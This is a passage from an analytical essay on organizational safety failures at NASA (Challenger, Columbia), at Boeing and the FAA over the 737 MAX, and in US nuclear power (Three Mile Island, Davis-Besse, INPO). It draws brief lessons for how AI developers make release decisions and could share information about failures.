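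Marshall's managers disputed the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might then have to wait until April. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, could see why the managers questioned the 53°F limit. But he thought the booster was qualified only down to 40°F, and could not see why NASA would accept a recommendation to fly below that.

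Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. According to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

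That silence resembles the deference that Driskell and Salas found among junior people under threat. Boisjoly himself explained that he stayed silent because he had said everything he could and accepted that managers had the right to decide.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that "the roles kind of switched" that evening, and that he did not realize it until days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and the engineers could not prove it.

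Nobody could have proved that the cold joints would fail. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that five of the six joints of that type held on the morning of the launch, so an engineer who had "proved" that cold joints fail would have been wrong about most of them. Evidence about this kind of risk seldom shows either that a part will fail or that it will hold, so whoever has to prove their case usually loses. If the burden had been to prove that the launch was safe, as it usually was, the same charts and doubts would have stopped it.

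An AI developer can shift the burden of proof in the same way without noticing. An uncertain test result is a reason to delay a release if the product team must show that the model is safe enough, but the release goes ahead if testers must first show that the model will cause serious harm.

### What senior officials never heard

The officials with the final say on the launch did not know about the dispute. Jesse Moore (head of Shuttle flights at NASA headquarters), Arnold Aldrich (programme manager) and Gene Thomas (launch director) all testified that nobody had told them of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said they would not have launched below 53°F if they had known of such a limit.

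Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to report that storms had driven off the ships due to recover the used boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that he considered the seals a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, replied that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

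Nobody invited a safety engineer to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission noted that Marshall's safety staff reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. NASA later created an independent technical authority to address this weakness.

### The foam strike and the pictures nobody took

Foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank stopped ice from forming, and the design rules prohibited any of it from breaking off and endangering the spacecraft. Pieces came off anyway, and Columbia needed more than 300 new heat-protection tiles after its first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist. Managers came to call foam loss "in-family", meaning within past experience, and to treat it as a maintenance problem.

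Managers had responded differently to an earlier debris strike. When debris hit the Shuttle Atlantis during launch in December 1988, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robot arm. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile, and its commander thought only a thick aluminium plate under the gap had prevented a burn-through. In 2003, NASA also learned of the strike on Columbia the day after launch, when analysts reviewed photographs. Managers did not ask the crew to inspect the damage, and they did not get pictures from anyone else.

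A decision three months earlier had made the later one easier. In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the tank near the struts that attach it to the Shuttle and hit a booster. NASA had classed every earlier loss it knew of from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, which it had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time, managers chose a weaker category and set a deadline that let two more missions fly first, the second of which was Columbia's final flight. A slide at the next flight review said the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns". That conclusion relied partly on the false claim that the design of that part of the tank had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss from that spot at 99%, while the Board's count implied about 90%.

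Engineers tried to get a better look at Columbia's wing. The Board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, describe three requests for images of the Shuttle in orbit and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager who knew how to obtain military images and agreed to look into it. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that NASA officially withdrew one informal request, and that a senior headquarters official turned down an Air Force surveillance agency's offer of help.

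Wald and Schwartz described the leader of the mission management team as unaware of the three requests. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the leader, Linda Ham, heard that somebody wanted pictures and asked several managers whether anyone had an official requirement for them. None did, and NASA cancelled its request to the Defense Department about 90 minutes after making it. Ham did not ask the engineers analysing the strike.

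The burden of proof had moved here too. To establish a requirement for pictures, the engineers would have needed evidence that the wing was damaged, which was what the pictures were meant to provide. Furniss reported that the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have saved the crew, although the Board did work out a rescue and a repair that might have succeeded.

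### Which threat the managers felt

Threat rigidity applies only if managers felt threatened, whereas normalization of deviance requires that they had stopped seeing a threat. The best evidence for threat rigidity comes from Thiokol on the night of the teleconference. Boisjoly had warned in July that the company might lose NASA's booster contract to a competitor. Under pressure from Marshall, the decision passed from a room full of engineers to four managers within half an hour, and they reverted to the company's usual practice of approving the launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that they reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him, and he and Lund remembered a calm, rational discussion. But Lund also said that he had never faced such a challenge from Marshall before, so the night did depart from normal practice.

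The theory fits NASA less well. Marshall's managers had been leaving the seals out of their reports since 1981, and the reporting rule lapsed in 1983 because officials thought the Shuttle had become routine. A sudden threat that night cannot explain habits that were already several years old. Control also stayed with middle managers, who kept the problem from their superiors, rather than moving to the top as the theory predicts. One headquarters official who signed a waiver for the joint in 1983 recalled the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had", as we would expect from normalization of deviance.

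The telephone call about the parachutes is harder to interpret. Mulloy and Reinartz may have thought the seal problem less worth reporting than the lost parachutes, or they may have avoided mentioning the seals because doing so could have stopped the launch. Mulloy's testimony supports the first reading, but he gave it after seven people had died, when he had a strong reason to present the omission as an honest judgement.

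The evidence for normalization is even stronger for Columbia. The contrast with Atlantis shows how much the response to a debris strike had changed in 14 years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the attitudes of Shuttle managers and engineers "clearly overconfident". But according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent support for the theory.

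Managers gave the foam loss of October 2002 a less strict label than they had given every similar loss they knew of. Normalization alone does not explain this, and the schedule may have played a part. NASA wanted to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on time. Delaying the next flight would have made that impossible and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought these schedule concerns appeared to have influenced the decision.

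NASA was also under schedule pressure before the loss of Challenger. It flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, but it found that NASA was straining to meet its own targets. The final review for Challenger took place while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors opened that mission's boosters and found more eroded O-rings.

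The two explanations therefore seem to work together. Managers had grown used to eroded rings and falling foam, so the threat they still felt was delay, and a warning from engineers looked like a cause of it. Mulloy's remark about April and the Node 2 date are fairly direct evidence of schedule pressure. Years of budget cuts and promises of cheap, frequent flights had a less direct influence, and neither inquiry shows a manager weighing money when making the decisions. Some people at NASA and its contractors never came to accept the danger as normal, including Boisjoly, Thompson, Ebeling and the engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia.

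Before both accidents, specific warnings reached managers but not the officials who could have acted on them. The managers mostly saw a threat to the schedule, and at Thiokol to a contract, rather than to the crew. At Thiokol, fewer people came to make the decisions, while at NASA middle managers and the usual committees continued to make them. Less information got through, although before Challenger much of this was a long-standing habit. The main shift in resources was Thiokol's small task force. In both cases, NASA kept its routine of flying first and finding the cause of problems later.

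## Boeing between the two 737 MAX crashes and after

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both times, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

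The 737 MAX stayed in service after the first crash, although Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had no history of harmless failures to reassure them. NASA's managers did have such a history, because they had seen damaged seals and falling foam do no harm on many flights.

The main account of what people at Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on internal emails, company documents and interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. The committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The documents the report quotes are stronger evidence than its judgements about motive.

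### An aircraft that had to need no simulator training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. One industry analyst estimated that designing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for putting new engines on the existing 737, a 1960s design. Boeing chose to replace the engines. The new ones were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail without a command from the pilots.

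Boeing also wanted pilots to move from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing promised a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

This objective limited what engineers could add to the aircraft. In 2013, one engineer asked for a computer-based check on the airspeed readings, which the Boeing 787 already had. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might have led to simulator training. According to the minutes of a meeting that June, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

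One of the people who agreed was an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates much of its work to these employees, who are supposed to represent the agency though Boeing pays them.

### What Boeing's staff knew before the first crash

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it has found no record of telling the FAA, and no rule required it to.

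Some senior people at Boeing did not know either. In March 2016, the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Teal told the Committee's staff that at the time he did not know about the simulator result, the software's reliance on a single sensor, or its ability to activate repeatedly.

Hours after the MCAS redesign was approved, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed had not heard about the redesign. The Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

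Engineers raised the right questions that June. One authorized representative asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. After a test pilot had trouble countering repeated MCAS activation, another engineer asked whether it was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot might fight the software and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. The Lion Air pilots later countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

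The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors' readings disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. It planned to fix the problem in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed more than 520 employees in the unit that did this delegated work. Of those who responded, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When a member of Congress asked about the survey in 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% understood how to report such pressure, though knowing how to report it does little to help employees who are afraid to do so.

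### The months between the crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, the sensor fault nearly caused an accident on the same aircraft's previous flight. MCAS forced the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warning messages but not the stabilizer's movements or how the crew had stopped them, so the next crew took off without that information. Even aviation's confidential reporting system would have had trouble identifying a fault in software that pilots did not know existed.

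On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and directed pilots to an existing emergency procedure. The FAA issued a similar emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had earlier let Boeing remove the name from the pilots' manuals. It then deleted the name from a draft of its directive, and later explained that a name missing from the manuals might confuse pilots in an emergency.

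Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, a Boeing official called MCAS "a little bit of software" and expected a fix in about six weeks. An official also said that the only thing worse than such a tragedy would be another one. Boeing's officials considered trained pilots part of the system and therefore the backup if MCAS failed.

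Boeing briefed the FAA on 17 December about how it had developed MCAS. It acknowledged that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign, and that it had identified the danger of false data from a single sensor but not fully analysed it. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules. The FAA then began its own first detailed analysis of MCAS, and a draft dated 8 February 2019 also found no violation. Both organizations were gathering information mainly to find out whether Boeing had complied with the rules, but an aircraft could comply and still be unsafe, as this one was.

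In a letter of 30 January, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual remained valid, and proposed that pilots' training on the software consist only of reading about it. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that it might not qualify as such minimal training under the agency's definition.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

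In early December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its life, even with the new instructions to pilots. That meant roughly one crash every two years for 30 years, in a fleet they expected to number 4,800 aircraft. A review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December.

The analysts assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this far too optimistic, since Boeing's test pilot had failed to do so. Of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help.

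The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and a rough calculation shows why the risk might have seemed tolerable until then. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months add up to about 270 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 3%. But if one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, the chance would have been nearly one in four. The case for waiting depended almost entirely on an assumption about how pilots would respond, and most of them had only just learned that MCAS existed.

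### Who decided to keep the aircraft flying

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, confirmed to the Committee's staff that the agency had decided the software changes could wait. Much like Boeing, he reasoned that designers rely on pilots to handle certain failures, so instructing the pilots was an adequate temporary measure. When asked, he said the discoveries about MCAS had not raised serious red flags.

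Bahrami, however, was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate, and the FAA would not tell the Committee which senior officials had known of it. It is therefore unclear who at the FAA had the estimate when the agency made its decision. Bahrami could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes, although emails show that a Boeing vice president arranged a call with him about Lion Air for 25 January.

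Stephen Dickson, who headed the FAA by the Committee's December 2019 hearing, gave another reason: the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later acknowledged in written answers that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. When the agency issued its emergency directive, it had already decided that the permanent fix would be a software change.

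Boeing could have paused deliveries without waiting for the FAA. Instead, it delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the factory, had urged Boeing to halt production in the summer of 2018 because exhausted staff and schedule pressure were affecting quality. According to Pierson, the programme's general manager replied that the military could halt work for such reasons because it was "not a profit-making organization". Pierson wrote to Boeing's board in February 2019 and received no answer. There is no evidence that production faults contributed to either crash, as Pierson accepts, but the board's silence suggests that Boeing handled internal warnings poorly.

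After the second crash, the FAA said it had no data that would justify grounding the aircraft. As at NASA, the burden of proof had shifted to those who thought the vehicle was unsafe. China, Britain, France and other countries grounded the MAX first. The FAA followed on 13 March, after Boeing showed it similarities between the two flights and a part from the wreckage consistent with MCAS having been active.

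### What changed after 2019

The grounding forced Boeing to change the aircraft. It planned for MCAS to use both sensors and activate only once, and in January 2020 it recommended the simulator training it had resisted for years. Boeing cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 in April 2019 and stopped the line in January 2020. It attributed the stoppage to the delay in recertification and the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft in storage.

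Boeing also described changes in how it worked. Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that the company had added quality checks at the factory. Its chief engineer said managers received regular training on how to treat authorized representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's efforts. By February 2024, according to The New York Times' *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report* (2024), Boeing had made changes to emphasize safety from its board down. The company acknowledged that it had more work to do.

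Congress ordered an outside review in 2020, and a panel of experts from government, industry and academia began it in March 2023. The panel drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Its report, published as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found that Boeing's written procedures for managing safety followed international standards. But the procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which confused employees. Senior managers and other staff also viewed the company's safety culture differently. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that employees who checked aircraft for the FAA doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. The Air Current, a trade publication, read the panel's report as evidence of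 "deep fractures" despite Boeing's many reorganizations.

Boeing had reorganized the management of the employees who work on the FAA's behalf, which the panel thought gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. Managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to choose whom to furlough. The panel's summary gives no percentage to show whether fear had fallen since the 2016 survey.

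Fear was also present at the FAA. In a draft 2020 survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues stayed silent.

According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, the review was already under way when a door plug, which fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The review panel did not investigate individual accidents, but it wrote that quality problems that became public during its work had increased its concern. A company with good reporting channels can still produce a faulty aircraft, so the panel's interviews are better evidence about those channels than the accident is. The interviews suggest that formal structure changed more than everyday practice did. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all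 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Rigidity or a commercial choice

Boeing's engineers had specific evidence of danger by 2016, and both Boeing and the FAA had it within weeks of the first crash. For years, Boeing had felt threatened by Airbus, a competitor it expected to match. Its forecast of a six-week fix suggests that it was also confident about MCAS, and in February 2019 the FAA described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Boeing and the FAA emphasized the pilots' response, which resembles the simple answers that Haunschild and Sullivan thought airlines might settle for after a run of similar accidents, although Boeing and the FAA did so after only one.

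Little evidence suggests that decisions moved to fewer people after the crash. Boeing and the FAA withheld information from pilots for a few days, but Boeing had been doing so since 2016, and airlines soon got Boeing to share more. Boeing assigned engineers to work on new software while it kept building and delivering aircraft and arguing for minimal training. This response looks more like routine rigidity than resource rigidity, and it does not clearly support the theory's prediction about control.

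Boeing's decisions before the first crash are easier to explain as a deliberate commercial choice. Under the Southwest contract, simulator training would cost Boeing money, and the 2013 minutes show staff choosing their description of MCAS with that cost in mind. In December 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot boasted to a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training.

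The evidence does not show whether Boeing kept delivering aircraft between the crashes to protect its sales or because it had reverted to habit. Minutes showing that its leaders considered pausing deliveries and decided against it because of the cost would suggest a commercial choice, while signs that they never considered a pause would suggest rigidity. The Committee's account of this period relies on bulletins, letters, briefings and later testimony, which do not settle the question.

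The FAA made the same decision, although it did not profit from selling the aircraft. The Committee blames the agency's closeness to Boeing. Another possibility is that officials at both organizations sincerely believed that pilots would cope, because they had relied on that belief when they designed and approved the aircraft.

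## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and at Davis-Besse

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in the American nuclear industry's worst accident. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had earlier produced a warning that might have prevented it. After the accident, American nuclear companies built a system for inspecting one another's plants and sharing far more news of failures. Davis-Besse belonged to that system, yet in 2002 its staff found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of their reactor. They had been cleaning up the signs of a leak for years.

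### The warning from 1977

The reactors at both plants kept their cooling water under high pressure so that it would not boil. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened to let off excess pressure and failed to close, so cooling water escaped. The operators judged how much water remained by the level in a tank connected to the reactor. As the pressure fell, steam formed in the system and pushed water into the tank, so the level rose. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, and they cut back the emergency pumps while the reactor was losing water.

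Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island. The crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at 9% of full power, and the core was not damaged. At Three Mile Island, the reactor had been running at nearly full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours.

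Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, and its engineers saw the danger. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated Three Mile Island for the president, traced what happened to their warning. Thirteen months before the accident, engineer Bert Dunn wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event would probably have uncovered the core if it had happened at full power. He wanted the company to tell operators clearly not to shut off the emergency pumps too early. Another department raised the concern that following the new instructions might overfill the system, and nobody had resolved it when the accident happened. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, had also warned in January 1978 that operators might make this mistake, but the agency did not alert the companies that ran the plants.

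Newspapers soon reported that Babcock & Wilcox's analyses might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less serious, if operators had received them in time. The NRC's 1979 memo *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* records that the agency's staff had to give their own judgement on the claim.

Dunn's memo was held up by an ordinary technical disagreement between two departments at Babcock & Wilcox, and nobody was responsible for making sure that a lesson from one plant reached the others. Threat rigidity does not explain this failure, because there is little sign that anybody at the company felt threatened.

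### How the industry inspects itself

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the main problems lay with people and organizations rather than equipment. It told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them. The companies were already creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which could do this, and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

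INPO sends a team, including experienced staff on loan from other companies, to each plant about every two years. The team watches operators at work, interviews employees and looks for practices that fall short of the industry's best. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out which ones matter to other plants, and sends its members recommendations. On later visits, inspectors check whether the plant has acted on them. If INPO had existed in 1978, somebody would have been responsible for making sure Dunn's warning reached the control rooms.

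After an inspection, INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly rated company has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

Peer pressure could be severe enough to force out executives, but at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it worked only after the regulator had closed the plant. The NRC shut Peach Bottom down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the two most senior executives, whom the NRC could not easily have removed, soon left.

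### Why competitors shared information

Three Mile Island damaged companies that had nothing to do with it. The NRC made the owners of similar reactors shut them down for changes, and it issued no new operating licences for almost a year. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other plant once the damage exceeded the ordinary insurance. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this situation. A careful company could lose its business because of a careless one, so it had good reason to teach the careless company what it knew and to complain if nothing changed.

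Sharing information about failures also harmed these companies less than it would harm most competitors. In 1979, an American electricity company typically had a monopoly in its own area and charged prices that a state commission approved, so it didn't lose customers by telling a company in another state how its valves had failed. Some people propose similar sharing among AI developers, but those developers sell to the same customers around the world.

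The companies also knew that the NRC would step in if they did not regulate themselves. Unlike INPO, the NRC could close a plant or fine its owner, and a company that ignored INPO's advice risked much closer scrutiny from the agency.

INPO shared its findings with its members but kept them from the public. It gave some reports to the NRC on the understanding that the agency would not release them. A public-interest group sued for access, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret. INPO argued that people would speak less frankly if their words might appear in a newspaper. This is plausible, but the secrecy also means that outsiders have to take much of INPO's success on trust.

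### Safer plants, but for several reasons

American plants became more reliable. In 1980, the average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so about once a year or less. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% two decades later. Operators have fewer emergencies to handle at a plant that seldom breaks down, though output is not a direct measure of safety.

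Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling, and presented INPO as a powerful force for change. The interviews are good evidence of how the system worked and why people went along with it, but weaker evidence of how much it improved safety, because in the same years the NRC tightened its rules, companies bought better simulators and rewrote their emergency procedures, and some of the worst plants closed. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits tougher regulation and enforcement, and traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements that had forced activists to learn how each plant might fail.

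Every company joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare with, and nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it. It still seems reasonable to believe that INPO helped, because it addressed the exact problem that had kept the 1977 warning from being acted on.

### Rust on the reactor at Davis-Besse

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor was a dome of carbon steel more than six inches thick. About 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through it so control rods could move in and out. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracked, water could escape, turn to steam and leave the acid behind. Engineers expected the acid to dry into harmless white crystals on the hot lid. But acid that stays wet dissolves carbon steel, and the rust turns the deposits red or brown.

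The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) is the most detailed account of what followed. In it, the agency frankly examines itself as well as the plant.

Inspectors viewed the lid by pushing a camera through small drain holes around its edge, and could see only 50–60% of the surface. In 1990, staff proposed cutting larger openings. Managers cancelled the plan in 1992, partly because they thought the cameras were good enough. Staff proposed it again in 1994, and managers put it off at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

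During the 1996 refuelling, the camera showed a light dusting of acid and some rust-coloured patches. The report on these deposits stayed open for nearly three years. There was more acid in 1998, and more of it was red. By 2000, people watching the video described "mountains" of it. About 15 gallons had run out of the drain holes, and the deposits near the centre blocked the camera. Workers washed the lid with heated water for a day, but somebody then removed the equipment without asking the engineer in charge. The lid went back on the reactor on schedule with acid still on it. The plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' persistence in cleaning the lid thoroughly. They had read the paperwork but had not looked at the lid or watched the videos.

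There were signs elsewhere in the building too. Acid in the air clogged the cooling units, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and the 2002 shutdown. Eventually the engineer responsible began planning each cleaning as soon as the last was finished. Filters on the leak detectors had once lasted a month, but came to last sometimes only a day. In 1999, the filters began to collect a reddish-brown powder. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide and suggested that it had probably come from "a very small steam leak".

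The detectors had been detecting a leak all along, but the plant's staff treated this as a fault in the detectors. To keep them running, staff installed extra air filters and moved the detectors' air intakes. They also got the NRC to relax a rule that could have forced a shutdown when detectors were out of service. They planned to look for the leak at the next refuelling, but made only routine inspections when it came.

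Davis-Besse had already had serious corrosion in 1998, when boric acid dissolved one nut on a large valve completely and another almost completely. The NRC penalized the company, which gave some of its staff an hour of training on acid corrosion. In May 2001, while red boric acid was sitting on the plant's own reactor, a plant engineer presented the lessons of the valve incident at an industry workshop. They included the failure to recognize that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion, and the last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!"

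### The postponed inspection

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of crack, running around the nozzles rather than along them. A nozzle with such a crack could break off and let the cooling water pour out. The NRC asked the operators of the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, operators had found cracks at every other plant of Davis-Besse's design.

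FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its planned spring refuelling. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002, with extra precautions, if FirstEnergy agreed to test every nozzle with methods that could find hidden cracks. NRC staff had asked questions about the plant's earlier inspections but had not checked the records themselves. The NRC's task force later found that these records did not match what the company had told the agency. In 2006, FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

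On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing one of the cracked nozzles when it tipped sideways, which should have been impossible with six inches of steel around it. Next to it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the carbon steel. A thin stainless-steel lining had been holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which it was never designed to do.

A US Energy Department summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, calls the event a near miss and notes that workers found the cavity by chance. Nobody was looking for a hole, but crediting chance is a little unfair to the NRC, since the workers were repairing the nozzle only because the agency had insisted on the tests.

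### What the regulator knew

The NRC had plenty of evidence of its own. One of its supervisors recorded the clogged coolers and filters in a daily logbook for about three years, and normally raised such problems at the regional office's morning meeting. Senior managers there remembered little about the problems. They were busy with plants in worse trouble and thought Davis-Besse was performing well. The agency's inspector at the plant learned of the acid on the lid in 2000, but did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He trusted the company to deal with it because he thought it had responded well to the damaged valve.

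The agency had also reasoned in 1993 that a leaking nozzle would leave enough acid for people to notice before the lid was seriously damaged. The reactor owners' group estimated that corrosion would take six years to exceed safe limits. But tests during the 1990s showed that the acid could eat about four inches of steel a year. At that rate it would go through the lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuellings. Some NRC staff knew of these results, but most did not.

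French regulators drew a different conclusion from much the same information. After a nozzle leaked at the Bugey plant in 1991, they required operators to remove the insulation and inspect the whole lid at every refuelling, and to use electrical tests that could find cracks before they leaked. French companies found it cheaper to start replacing the lids. The NRC did not require such tests, citing the radiation workers would receive while doing them. The concern was legitimate, but the task force found no sign that anyone had given the agency detailed estimates of the dose.

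Two groups that might have put the evidence together had just closed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an office to study failures across the industry, then abolished it in 1999 to save effort. Davis-Besse created an independent safety engineering group after a serious equipment failure in 1985 and disbanded it in 2000. That group had looked at the leaks without achieving much, so keeping it might not have changed the outcome. But both closures suggest that groups created after a scare are easy to cut once people are no longer afraid.

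### How a plant inside the system missed the leak

INPO and other industry groups could give Davis-Besse information, but the plant had to use it. A 1995 industry handbook listed clogged air coolers as a sign of a small leak. The owners' group had warned in 1993 that leaking nozzles could corrode the lid, but the NRC's task force found that most of the plant's engineers and managers did not know about this warning. The owners' group did not check whether its members followed its advice. Davis-Besse finished processing a report on the cracks at Oconee only after it had found the hole in its own reactor.

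The plant had also lost many of the people who would have done the reading. Between 1991 and 2001, its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123 and its engineering budget by almost 60% after inflation. Over half of the engineers responsible for particular systems had less than three years' experience in the role. The engineer in charge of controlling acid corrosion also looked after several other systems.

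According to the NRC's task force, some outside reviewers noted the long history of leaks and the damaged valve but did not connect the symptoms. The task force does not say whether INPO was among them. INPO inspected Davis-Besse, as it did every other plant, and its inspectors either missed the leak or failed to get the company to find it. INPO's ratings and reports are private, so the public could not see or challenge its conclusions.

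### Threat in one case and routine in the other

The same five questions give very different answers for the industry after 1979 and for Davis-Besse between 1996 and early 2002.

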